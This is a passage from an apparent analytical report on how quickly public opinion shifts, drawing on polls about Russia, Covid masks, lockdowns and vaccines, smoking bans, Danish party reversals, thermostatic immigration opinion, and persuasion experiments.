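Fear could still have a smaller effect on the results. People can lie instead of avoiding a question, or refuse the whole interview and so never appear in the results. Levada weights its samples by age, sex and education, but this doesn't correct for frightened people being missing from every group.

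The warming of 2025 is ambiguous for the same reason. When state television began to praise an American president, some Russians may have come to like the United States more, while others may have liked it all along and felt safer saying so. Either effect would raise the figure, then lower it again when the official tone cooled.

Differences between groups suggest that many people still answer frankly. In Levada Center's *Attitudes towards China, the United States, the EU, and Ukraine* (2026), half of those under 25 had a good opinion of the United States, and some people told interviewers that they disapproved of Vladimir Putin, which is surely riskier. Questions about foreign countries may be safer to answer than questions about the war, so Levada's figures for them are probably more reliable. Still, a 30-point swing in these polls reflects a change in what Russians are willing to say aloud,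 and their private opinions could have changed much less.

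## Public-health measures and the gap between compliance and belief

Polls about foreign countries record only opinions, but health measures also require people to do something, so pollsters can ask about behaviour (do you wear a mask?), policy support (should masks be compulsory?) and belief (do masks work?). During and after the Covid-19 pandemic, these three moved at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions.

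### Masks

On 3 April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, reversed its earlier advice and recommended masks in public. When Gallup first asked, between 6 and 12 April, 51% of Americans said they had worn a mask in the past week. That rose to 64% a week later and 75% the week after, and later reached 86%.

Belief also moved quickly, but not as far. Gallup (2020) asked whether masks or hand-washing did more to prevent infection, and the share rating masks at least as highly as hand-washing rose from 11% in late March to 32% in mid-April. Two-thirds still thought hand-washing was better, but 66% of that group had worn a mask at least sometimes in the past week, compared with 75% of those who rated masks at least as highly. People who favored hand-washing could wear masks without contradicting themselves, because the official reason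 for wearing one was to protect others.

A party gap in mask wearing opened almost at once. Donald Trump announced the new advice and said he would not follow it. By 13 and 14 April, 75% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had worn a mask in the past week, according to Gallup (2020). Yet Gallup found no substantial difference between the parties in how far beliefs about masks had moved. Beliefs moved much more among older people than younger people. The share who thought hand-washing was more effective than masks fell from 83% to 46% among people aged 65 and over, but only from 88% to 85% among those under 35.

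The gap in behaviour then narrowed. Pew Research Center's *More Americans say they are regularly wearing masks in stores* (2020) reports that the share of Republicans who said they regularly wore masks rose from 53% in early June to 76% in August, while the share of Democrats rose from 76% to 92%. Between those surveys, infections surged in the South and Southwest, more Republican leaders ordered people to wear masks, and Trump wore one in public.

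In Britain, far more people believed in masks and wanted them to be compulsory than wore them. When YouGov polled Britons in July 2020, before the government announced that masks would be compulsory in English shops, seven in ten thought that wearing one helped public health, and 80% wanted masks to be compulsory in shops. But YouGov's *Most Britons are now wearing a mask* reports that only 38% had worn one in the fortnight before 12 July. The rule took effect on 24 July, and that weekend the figure was 57%. An earlier rule for public transport had raised it only from 21% to 27%.

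Among Britons who had not worn a mask in the past week, 22% told YouGov it was because masks weren't mandatory. The rule requiring masks in shops therefore seems to have got people to do something most of them already approved of.

### How far to trust reports of behaviour

All these figures are self-reported, and the answers vary a lot with the question. *Coronavirus and the social impacts on Great Britain* (2020), based on a weekly survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), puts the share who had worn a face covering in the past seven days at 71% in mid-July, 84% between 22 and 26 July and 96% a week later. YouGov's figure of 57% comes from the same few days as the 84%.

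Part of the difference is that the ONS counted only people who had left home, but 94% of adults had, so the figure for all adults would still be at least 79%. YouGov also asked about a fortnight rather than a week, which should have raised its figure. More than 20 points of the gap must come from the wording, the samples or how people responded. Ipsos' *Face masks becoming normal but a flashpoint while ‘COVID-secure’ behaviours sticking* (2020) found 70% in the week before the rule began, up from 19% in April.

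American polls have the same problem. By July nearly nine in ten Americans said they had worn a mask in the past week, but when Gallup asked how often they wore one outside the home, only 44% said "always". Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say they regularly wore a mask in stores* (2020) reports that in June about two-thirds said they regularly wore a mask, while fewer than half said that most people in their area did. People may not have noticed what strangers were wearing, but some may also have exaggerated how often they wore a mask themselves.

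A new law probably increases such exaggeration, because people who shop without a mask would then have to admit to breaking a rule. The jump in reported mask-wearing when a law takes effect is therefore one of the least reliable parts of the record.

Wales had no rule requiring masks in shops at the time, so it provides a rough check. Between the two ONS surveys in late July, the share of shoppers who said they had worn a mask rose from 74% to 96% in England and from 58% to 70% in Wales. If England would have seen the same rise as Wales without the rule, the rule accounts for about ten of England's 22 points. But the true effect could easily have been twice as large or close to zero, because the ONS probably interviewed only about 60 people in Wales each week, and Wales introduced its own rule for public transport on 27 July.

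### Lockdowns

Support for lockdowns in the United States fell about as fast as support for any policy on record. AP-NORC polled Americans four times in spring 2020 about requiring people to stay at home except for essential errands. Chase and Swanson (2020) report the first two results, Beaumont and Fingerhut (2020) the third, and the Associated Press (2020) the last.

| In favour of stay-at-home orders | April | 30 April–4 May | 14–18 May | 11–15 June |
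|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 80% | 71% | About 60% | About 50% |
| Republicans | 70% | 57% | 45% | About 30% |
| Democrats | 91% | 84% | 78% | About 60% |
| Gap between the parties | 21 points | 27 points | 33 points | About 30 points |

Support for the orders fell by about 15 points a month. The news reports attributed the fall largely to Republicans, whose leaders were pressing to reopen businesses. That explanation fits the first month, when support fell by 25 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats, widening the party gap by 12 points. After mid-May, support kept falling in both parties, but it fell at least as fast among Democrats as among Republicans, so the gap stopped growing.

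States were also lifting their orders, so some people may have changed their opinions because the situation had changed, even though their values hadn't. Worry fell less than support did. The share of people at least moderately worried that they or a relative would be infected fell from 78% to 68%.

In Britain, 93% supported the first national lockdown in March 2020 and 85% supported the one in January 2021, according to YouGov, a drop of less than one point a month. This isn't fairly comparable with the American figures, because both British polls were taken at the start of a lockdown, whereas the American ones followed opinion as the orders wore on. British support for other restrictions did last a long time. In July 2021, 66% told YouGov (2021) that masks should stay mandatory in shops and some other enclosed places after most restrictions ended.

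### Covid vaccines

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated against Covid rose from 50% in September 2020 to 74% in March 2021, or four points a month. In Britain, ONS (2021) found that positive sentiment towards the vaccine rose from 78% in December 2020 to 94% in March 2021, or about five points a month.

Much of the rise in Americans' willingness to be vaccinated was a recovery from a drop in September 2020. That month, Trump was suggesting that a vaccine could be ready before the election, and Kamala Harris, then running for vice-president, said she would not take one on Trump's word alone. The Hill's *Willingness to get COVID-19 vaccine up 13 points since September* reports Gallup's view that these statements could have affected the answers. Democrats' willingness had dropped to 53%, but by December Gallup found it at 83%. Republicans were then at 45% and independents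 at 59%, and all three figures were nearly the same as in July. The gain from July to March was therefore probably only about ten points.

The measure also mixes opinion with behaviour, because Gallup counts people who have already been vaccinated as willing. By March 2021 they made up 32% of adults. The measure would not capture any later regret among them, so it has little room to fall as vaccination spreads.

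Democrats and Republicans were roughly level on vaccines in Gallup's September poll and 38 points apart in December. YouGov found a similar split among American registered voters. Between 2020 and early 2021, the share who had been vaccinated or would be as soon as they could rose from 21% to 73% among Democrats and from 21% to 41% among Republicans. Nearly all the change came from people who had wanted to see what happened to others first, a group that shrank from 45% to 13%. The share saying they would "never" take the vaccine stayed at about 23%.

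Even that group changed. TribLive reports that Gallup found 20% of adults in September 2021 did not plan to be vaccinated, down from 26% in March. By September, 56% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose, more than had been willing to be vaccinated the previous December. Some had presumably changed their minds, while others may have been vaccinated for a job or a trip but kept their doubts.

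### Childhood vaccines

Opinion on childhood vaccines has moved far more slowly. The share of Americans who told Gallup it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) puts the share at 72% in October 2026. Gallup's own report, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), treats the three-point rise since 2024 as slight, and it could be due to chance.

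Walker also reports that 27% of Republicans and Republican leaners gave those answers, which can't be right. This group makes up about 45% of adults, so even if everyone else gave those answers, the national figure would be about 67%, not 72%. The 27% probably covers only "extremely important". If so, the share of Republicans giving that answer fell from 52% in 2019 to 27% in 2026, or 3.6 points a year.

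The national decline was fastest from 2019 to 2024, at three points a year. Willingness to have a Covid vaccine rose about 16 times as fast between September 2020 and March 2021.

| What the polls measured | Type | Start | End | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: wore a mask in the past week | Behaviour | 51%, early April 2020 | 75%, two weeks later | +52 |
| Britain: wore a mask in the past fortnight | Behaviour | 38%, 12 July 2020 | 57%, two weeks later | +41 |
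| US: masks at least as effective as hand-washing | Belief | 11%, late March 2020 | 32%, mid-April 2020 | About +25 |
| US: in favour of stay-at-home orders | Policy support | 80%, April 2020 | 50%, June 2020 | −15 |
| Britain: positive about the Covid vaccine | Mixed | 78%, Dec 2020 | 94%, March 2021 | +5 |
| US: willing to have a Covid vaccine | Mixed | 50%, Sept 2020 | 74%, March 2021 | +4 |
| US: childhood vaccination extremely or very important | Belief | 84%, 2019 | 69%, 2024 | −0.25 |
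| US: schools should require the measles vaccine | Policy support | 82%, 2019 | 69%, 2025 | −0.2 |

The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) and concerns the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Republicans account for most of the decline. Their support for the school requirement fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, while Democrats' support held steady. The share of Republicans saying that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks fell much more slowly, from 91% in 2016 to 78% in 2025, or 1.4 points a year compared with 4.5 for the school requirement. Many Republicans seem to have concluded that the vaccine is good but that the government shouldn't require it.

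Belief that vaccines are safe has not fallen overall since before the pandemic. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that 54% of people called childhood vaccines "very safe" in 2019, 70% in 2022, 63% in 2025 and 57% in spring 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in February 2026 found that 84% considered vaccines safe for children, little changed since 2020 (CMM, *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines*, 2026). In October, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines in both parties, although about half of parents wrongly thought it healthier to space vaccines out.

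The same Harvard poll shows that a change in one measure may not carry over to another. Trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in a year, after the Trump administration appointed new leaders of federal health agencies, but support for requiring vaccination at school barely moved, from about four in five to 77%. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* suggests why. Only 49% of the requirement's supporters in 2025 gave trust in government agencies as a major reason, while 84% feared that diseases like measles would come back.

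(The 77% is higher than Pew's 69% a few months earlier, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll found 74%. The questions were worded differently, so these readings aren't evidence of a recovery.)

Childhood vaccination rates have been falling at the same time, and exemptions from school requirements have been rising, according to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026). Vaccination rates can fall even when most people's beliefs hold steady, because a minority of parents with doubts can be enough to lower them.

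### Smoking bans and whether belief follows the law

The mask figures might be taken to mean that a government can change behaviour by law and wait for belief to follow. This is plausible because people may find that a rule they dreaded is easy to live with, and when everyone around them complies, they may assume that everyone approves. If belief does follow the law, support should be fairly flat before the law and rise after it, especially among the people it inconveniences most.

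Bans on smoking in bars and restaurants are a better test than Covid rules, because countries argued about them for years before the bans took effect on a known date. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France’s Indoor Smoke-Free Law* compares a survey before the ban with others about one year and five years after it. Smokers' support for smoke-free bars rose from 29% to 61% and then to 77%, while non-smokers' support rose from 62% to 82% and then to 88%. With only one survey before the ban, the study can't show whether support was already rising.

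In New Zealand, support for smoke-free pubs and bars was already rising before the law took effect. According to *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, support almost doubled between 2001 and 2005. It was 56% in November 2004, just before the law, and 69% the following April. If 69% is almost double the 2001 figure, support started at a little over 35%, and about 20 of the 33 or so points came before the law. That is around half a point a month, which is fast for a long-running opinion but very slow compared with the Covid figures. Support then rose by 13 points in five months, and among smokers it rose from 22% to 42%. The law, or the publicity around it, seems to have sped up the change.

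As with masks in Britain, many New Zealanders accepted the principle behind the ban before it took effect, and before they supported the ban itself. In 2004, 81% agreed that bar workers had a right to a smoke-free workplace, and a year later 91% did. The 2004 figure was 25 points higher than support for smoke-free bars that November.

Results like these are easy to overinterpret. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* found that employees' support for a total workplace smoking ban rose from 76% to 87% between two rounds of interviews. In percentage points, support rose most among hotel staff, from 59% to 81%, and their workplaces had no smoking rules in the first round. A new rule may explain that rise, but hotel staff's support also started lowest and so had the most room to increase. On the log-odds scale, support rose slightly more among kindergarten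 staff, from 89% to 97%, than among hotel staff.

These totals don't follow individuals, but for the fastest changes that hardly matters. Generational replacement is far too slow to explain a 30-point fall in support for lockdowns within two months, so people must have changed their answers (unless supporters had stopped responding to polls). Opinion on smoking bans took longer to change, so a panel is more useful there. *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* (Pursell, Allwright and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 288 Irish bar workers before the country's ban and reached 220 of them again a year later, when support for the law had risen. However, they were volunteers, and any who left the trade because of the ban would have been harder to find, so the rise among bar workers in general may have been smaller.

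Public support has not grown under other laws. Every American state requires the measles vaccine for public school, yet support for the requirement has fallen. Stay-at-home orders lost support while many people were still living under them. The difference may be what people experience once a rule is in force. Most customers notice at once that a smoke-free pub is more pleasant, whereas the burden of a lockdown grows every week. When a vaccination requirement works, parents don't see measles, so they have little to remind them why the requirement exists.

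There is little evidence on what happens when a rule ends. England dropped its mask rule on 19 July 2021, and YouGov found that the share of people aged 18 to 24 who had worn a mask in the previous two weeks fell from 58% to 46%, while the share in older groups hardly changed. But YouGov did the interviews on 21 and 22 July, so most of those two weeks came before the rule ended. A drop of 12 points in such a small age group could also be largely due to chance.

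## Why some opinions move faster than others

Some opinions take decades to move ten points in national polls, while others take a month. Events explain part of the difference, but most people learn about events from others, usually politicians, journalists or experts. How far opinion moves therefore depends on who is speaking, whether their audience trusts them and whether anyone equally trusted is saying the opposite.

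### How people take in what leaders say

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller, gives an influential account of why some opinions move faster than others. Its central idea, the Receive-Accept-Sample model, has three steps. First, people have to receive a message, and those who follow politics receive far more messages. Second, they accept or reject it. People who know which side a message comes from can reject it for clashing with their party or values, while people who know little about politics accept much of what reaches them. Third, when a pollster calls, people build an answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues.

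The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Suppose Democrats make a new argument, and consider its effect on three groups of Republicans (the numbers are invented):

- Those who ignore politics have a 20% chance of hearing it and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do, so it persuades 16% of them.
- Those with a moderate interest have a 60% chance of each, so it persuades 36%.
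- Those who follow politics closely have a 95% chance of hearing it but only a 20% chance of accepting it, so it persuades 19%.

If leaders of both parties make the same argument, nobody has a partisan reason to reject it, and support is highest among people who follow politics most closely. If the leaders disagree, attentive people side with their own party and opinion splits. Zaller calls these patterns the *mainstream effect* and the *polarization effect* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Divided leaders may change as many minds as united ones, but in opposite directions, so national opinion moves less overall.

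Zaller's main example is the Vietnam War. In 1964 leaders of both parties supported American involvement, and the Senate authorised the use of force by 88 votes to 2. Leaders later divided, and by 1970 well-informed liberals and conservatives had too. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports that between 1964 and 1966 the best-informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more supportive. Liberals and conservatives might have come to disagree by thinking for themselves, but that doesn't easily explain why these two groups of liberals moved in opposite directions. The pro-war message was still much more prominent than the new anti-war one, which in Zaller's account only the most attentive liberals had picked up.

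Partisans can swap positions on an issue, as they did on the budget deficit between 2007 and 2011. In December 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By December 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to call it one. In both years, the gap between the parties was largest among the best-informed people.

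Zaller has since qualified the theory in two ways that matter for measuring speed. The first comes from Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their candidate's positions but give them little weight when they vote, so some fast movement in polls may be lip service. The second is that leaders often avoid positions they expect the public to reject. John F. Kennedy privately thought the United States had no hope of staying in Vietnam, but believed voters would not re-elect him if he let it fall to the Communists. If politicians mostly try to lead where they expect people to follow, the cases researchers can measure will make the public look easier to lead than it is.

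### Danish parties that changed their minds

A *leader cue* is a signal from a party or public figure about which position followers should take. The best way to measure its effect outside an experiment is to question the same people before and after a party reverses its policy, but researchers seldom know about a reversal in advance. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) relied on a prediction instead. After the 2008 financial crisis, Slothuus expected Danish parties to propose welfare cuts, so the panel survey included questions about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them.

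Two of the guesses came true. In 2010 the centre-right government cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, a change of position for both the Liberal Party and the Danish People's Party. In a New Year's speech in 2011, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

The panel answered five surveys around these events. According to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, average support for the benefit cut among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 in March and April 2010 to 0.71 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among voters whose party had changed position. The views of other parties' voters did not change. On each issue, voters whose party had changed position shifted around 15 points more than similar people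 whose party had not. In one case the surveys before and after were less than two months apart, so these voters moved by at least seven points a month.

The researchers call these percentage points, but the figures appear to be average ratings. A rise of 15 points on such a scale could mean that 15% of voters switched from complete opposition to complete support, or that everyone became a little more favourable. On average, these voters also leaned slightly towards the cuts before their parties did. Still, Slothuus and Bisgaard report that people who had opposed the cuts changed their views as well, and that the effects lasted.

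The country as a whole moved less. If the parties that reversed have 40% of the voters, a 15-point shift among those voters raises the national average by only six points. The shift also pushes voters of different parties further apart. Slothuus and Petersen found this in *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, an earlier analysis of the same two reversals. A whole country would move as fast as these Danish voters only if all the main parties changed position together.

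The study followed the same people, which rules out that the parties had attracted new voters who already liked the cuts. It can't show whether those people copied their party or found its arguments convincing, though Slothuus leans towards the second. *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, an earlier Danish study by Slothuus, likewise found that parties can sway their supporters but that even strong partisans don't follow uncritically.

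### Television news and short-term change

*What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared parties with other sources of messages, using the 80 repeated policy questions described earlier. Pollsters had repeated each question after about three months on average, and opinion on a typical question had moved by about five points. Coders went through summaries of the evening television news from two months before the first poll until the second. For each relevant story, they recorded who was speaking or acting and scored that source's position on the policy from −2 (clearly against) to +2 (clearly for).

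A regression then estimated how far opinion moved for each extra story scored +1, holding constant the first poll result and news from all other sources.

| Who or what the story reported | Change in support per favourable story (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| News commentators and reporters | +4.3 | Yes |
| Experts and research | +3.4 | Yes |
| Events with no identifiable human actor | +0.5 | No |
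| Unfriendly foreign countries | +0.5 | No |
| The opposition party | +0.4 | Borderline |
| The president | +0.3 | No |
| Friendly or neutral foreign countries | +0.1 | No |
| The president's own party | −0.1 | No |
| Interest groups | −0.4 | Borderline |
| Courts | −2.0 | Yes, but unstable |

Page and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust, because viewers could regard experts and commentators as neutral but saw many interest groups as selfish. In more than 20 cases, opinion moved away from the position of such a group, although environmental groups seemed to have some success. The president's popularity also mattered. A favourable story moved opinion by about 0.6 points when at least half the public approved of the president, and by almost nothing otherwise. They estimate that a popular president who campaigns hard can shift opinion by five or ten points over several months, but the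 0.6-point effect could be due to chance.

A single remark by a newsreader almost certainly doesn't move national opinion by four points. Commentators may have voiced a view that was already spreading among journalists and politicians, who were passing it on in many other ways. They may also have been following their audience. Page and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and it is hard to rule out that commentators followed their audience because the study had no polls between the two it compared.

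Support for the SALT II arms treaty fell by 19 points between June and November 1979, but the cause is hard to identify. Page and colleagues point to the retired generals and arms experts who were criticising the treaty on the news. Smith blamed Senate opposition and the row over Cuba, which were in the news during the same few months, so either explanation fits.

The model accounted for 57% of the variation in how far opinion moved, but that figure is inflated because the model used 21 explanatory variables on only 80 cases. That many variables filled with random numbers would account for about a quarter of the variation on average. The usual correction reduces the 57% to 41%.

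Events may also matter more than they appear to in the table. Before the researchers adjusted for the other sources, each favourable event went with a change of 1.1 points, which was distinguishable from zero. If events change opinion mainly through what commentators and politicians say about them, holding those reactions constant removes most of the effect. And few if any of the 80 questions can have followed a shock as large as the invasion of Ukraine was for Finns.

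Some of the effect of news wore off quickly. When favourable stories ran *before* the first poll, support tended to fall by the second, as if opinion drifted back once the coverage stopped. Support for the policy named first in the question fell by 2.7 points on average. Pollsters tend to ask about a proposal while it is in the news, which is often when support is highest, so some short-term declines in polls reverse a temporary rise.

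### Thermostats and immigration

Opinion can also change because government policy changes while people's preferences stay the same. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees will ask for more heat at 17 and less at 23. Similarly, voters who want moderate public spending will ask for more when the government cuts it and less when the government spends freely. This movement against the direction of policy is the *thermostatic response*, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien described in 1995.

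*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to show how large the effect could be. In the example, policies range from 0 (the most government) to 100 (the least), and Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of the public wants a policy below 30, a third wants one between 30 and 70, and a third wants one above 70. Under Democrats, only the first group says the government should do more, so a poll finds 33% support for more government. Under Republicans, the middle group says so too, and the poll finds 67%, even though nobody's preferred policy has changed.

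Real swings in opinion are smaller and more gradual, because policy changes slowly and many people think it is about right. Most people also don't follow policy closely enough to adjust their survey answers to it. Coggins and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because they can guess what policy is like from the president's party.

Americans' recent answers about immigration look like a thermostatic response on a large scale. These are the results from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), which gives the full series:

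| Poll | Want less immigration | Keep at present level | Want more | Immigration is a good thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28% | 36% | 34% | 77% |
| 2023 | 41% | 31% | 26% | 68% |
| 2024 | 55% | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 2025 | 30% | 38% | 26% | 79% |
| 2026 | 29% | 35% | 31% | 73% |

The share wanting less immigration fell by 25 points between June 2024 and June 2025. Support for same-sex marriage took about eight years to move that far, even during its fastest sustained rise. Between the two immigration polls, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, illegal border crossings dropped sharply and the government suspended refugee programmes. As with the question on defence spending, people were comparing immigration with its present level, so they could have changed their answer without changing the level they preferred.

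Other survey answers fit this reading. Support for hiring many more Border Patrol agents fell from 76% in 2024 to 59% and then 49%, perhaps because people thought the job was getting done. In a separate Gallup series, the share satisfied with the level of immigration rose from 32% in January 2025 to 42% a year later.

But the thermostat model can't explain everything in the table. The share of people saying immigration is a good thing rose by 15 points in a year and then fell by six, though that question has no obvious connection with the current level of immigration. Among Republicans, the share rose from 39% to 64% and then fell to 50%. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that changing political messages and the fall in illegal immigration both contributed.

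Leader cues could explain much of the shift among Republicans. According to Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025), the share of Republicans wanting less immigration fell from 88% to 48% once their own party was in charge of the border. Cues explain the shift among Democrats less well. VOA's *Poll*, an article on the 2024 results, reports that the share of Democrats wanting less immigration rose from 18% to 28% in a year, while a Democrat was president. The next year that share fell to 16%, and the share among independents fell by 21 points. Since all three groups moved in the same direction that year, a change in the facts is a simpler explanation than leader cues.

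The longer record also suggests that people respond to more than the president's party. The share wanting less immigration fell from 50% in 2009 to 38% in 2016 under Barack Obama, a Democrat, but it should have risen if people were responding only to his party.

Support for reducing immigration has changed a lot over the decades but ended up close to where it started. It was 33% when Gallup first asked the question in 1965, reached 65% in the 1990s, and was 29% in 2026.

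(The level depends heavily on the wording. YouGov's *More Americans oppose than support a proposal to increase vetting procedures* (2025) found in December 2025 that 38% wanted fewer *legal* immigrants or none at all. Gallup's wording has stayed the same, so its trend is unaffected.)

### Issues that swing and issues that drift

Only some opinions behave like this. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, sort American issues into three types:

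- On *partisan* issues, such as taxes, health care and the size of government, the parties take opposite sides year after year. These are the thermostatic issues, on which opinion swings back and forth against the party of the president.
- On *nonpartisan* issues, such as space exploration and national parks, the parties mostly agree, so a change of president tells people little about policy. Opinion may stay still or wander, but it has no reason to follow the electoral cycle.
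- On *cultural shift* issues, opinion drifts in one direction for decades whoever governs. The examples are the rights of Black people, women and gay people.

The same four researchers had tested the idea in *Beyond the Thermostat*. They averaged the yearly change in the liberal share of answers, reversing the sign for years with a Republican president, so a negative average means opinion moved away from the president's party. Of 21 partisan series longer than 30 years, 20 were negative, and the typical movement was about half a point a year. Of ten series on issues that divide the parties only occasionally, four were negative, none of them clearly. The three equality series moved in a liberal direction, by 0.35 points a year on race, 0.44 on women's rights and 0.68 on gay rights.

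This helps explain why most opinions seem to change so slowly over several decades. A partisan opinion that moves half a point a year against one president will shift four points in eight years, then move back under the next president, so a line fitted to the whole series will be nearly flat.

The 20 out of 21 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the series overlap (for example, health and health care reform are separate entries) and all of them depend on the same few changes of president. The researchers also used their own judgement to decide which issues counted as partisan, and they present the results more as an illustration than as a formal test.

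A bigger problem for forecasting is that the third type describes opinions that have already been moving for a long time, and it can't be used to predict which opinion will start moving next. Atkinson and colleagues expect such changes to last, since a new president gives people no reason to reverse them. The fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage since 2022 suggests that an issue can leave this category, at least for one party's voters.

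### What speeds opinion up and what slows it down

| Influence | Effect on speed | A measured case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Can speed change up more than anything else | Support for joining NATO rose 34 points in Finland within about six months | Strong, though facts and news coverage are hard to separate |
| Agreement among leaders | Speeds change up | Danish voters moved about 15 points when their party reversed | Strong for a party's own voters, weaker for whole countries |
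| Low prior knowledge | Speeds change up if the message gets through | Support for SALT II fell 19 points in five months | Mixed |
| Personal contact | Speeds change up gradually | People who learned of a gay friend or relative became over 20 points more likely to support same-sex marriage | Fairly good for individuals, weak for national change |
| Party identity | Speeds change up within a party, slows it across the country | Voters of the other Danish parties did not move | Strong |
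| Organised opposition | Probably slows change | Opinion on same-sex marriage moved against the better-funded side | Weak |

New facts have the largest effects on opinion, but only when they are hard to dispute or ignore. The share of Americans wanting less immigration rose from 41% in June 2001 to 58% that October, after the attacks of 11 September, and about half of that rise had reversed by the following June. AP-NORC's *Trump's approval on immigration remains steady* (2026) found opinion on immigration largely unchanged after three deaths linked to encounters with immigration officers in one week. By then most people had presumably made up their minds about the enforcement campaign and could interpret the deaths to fit their views.

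The evidence that agreement among leaders moves public opinion is weaker for whole countries, because national leaders usually unite in response to an event that would have moved opinion anyway. Slothuus attributes high public support for Covid restrictions in Denmark to agreement between the parties, but the public was facing the virus too. Opinion can also shift without such agreement. In Sweden, many Social Democratic voters came to support joining NATO while their leaders still opposed it.

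People should be easier to persuade on issues they know little about and harder to persuade on familiar ones, such as abortion. Zaller cites a study by Achen and Bartels in which only nine of 935 Americans had no opinion on abortion in 1982. Their answers in 1982 and 1997 were almost as closely related as their party identification in those years. But the Danish early retirement scheme was also familiar, and opinion on it moved quickly. Perhaps people knew the scheme well but had never had to ask whether the country could afford it. People who know very little are also often the hardest to reach, so their opinions don't necessarily change quickly.

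Party identity strongly influences people's opinions, but people can change party. As the American parties moved apart on abortion in the 1990s, some well-informed people who cared about the issue changed their views to match their party, while others changed party. Such party switching limits how far a party can change its voters' views on the issues they care about most.

Organised opposition is the hardest influence to measure, because opponents organise when they see opinion moving against them. A campaign that slowed a change from three points a year to two would look like a failure in the polls, because opinion would still be moving against it. Zaller's theory implies that a well-publicised opposing message should cancel much of the original message's effect, and his *Information, Values, and Opinion* applies a model with two competing messages to the Vietnam War. In the television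 study, however, opinion tended to move against groups that viewers distrusted. An opponent therefore seems to need the public's trust as well as its attention. Protesters against the Vietnam War had little of that trust, and Page and colleagues count them among the groups that seem to have put the public off in 1969 and 1970, even though many of their positions later became widely accepted.

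## How much persuasion moves people and how long it lasts

Polls show how far opinion has moved but seldom why. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers choose at random who receives it. If the people who received it end up agreeing with a policy more than those who didn't, the message is the likely reason, since the two groups were otherwise alike.

The *immediate effect* is the gap between the groups just after the message or conversation. In most AI experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, so the effect is in scale points. Suppose average agreement is 60 among people who have just talked to a persuader and 50 among people who have just talked about something else. The immediate effect is ten points. If the averages a month later are 54 and 50, four of the ten points remain, so the *retention* is 40%.

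Researchers often call these units percentage points, but as with the Danish voters' ratings, a rise in the average doesn't show how many people changed sides.

### Campaigns, canvassers and television

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and ran nine more. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. It sometimes worked long before polling day, but the effect faded. It was more effective in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply rely on party labels.

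The same two researchers have also found conversations that changed people's views for months. In their 2016 trial in South Florida, 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, encouraging them to see things from a transgender person's point of view. Prejudice fell and remained lower three months later. Later trials, published in 2020, involved 6,869 voters. In one of them, arguments alone did not change views on unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers and voters also swapped personal stories without judging each other, views softened by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would be a shift of about four percentage points.

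Television is harder to test because people choose what to watch. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu got around this by using channel numbers. Americans watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies gave the conservative channel Fox News different numbers in different places for reasons unrelated to local politics. Watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points.

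In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested how long the effect of a single exposure to partisan news lasts. In one experiment, 3,367 Americans watched either a Fox clip against breaking up big technology companies, a clip in favour from the liberal channel MSNBC, or a cooking clip. Just afterwards, 64% of the Fox group wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of the cooking group. A week later the figures were 75% and 77%, so the effect had shrunk from 13 percentage points to two, or about 15% of its original size. More of the effect remained when measured by how many companies people wanted to break up, with 37% remaining for Fox and 47% for MSNBC.

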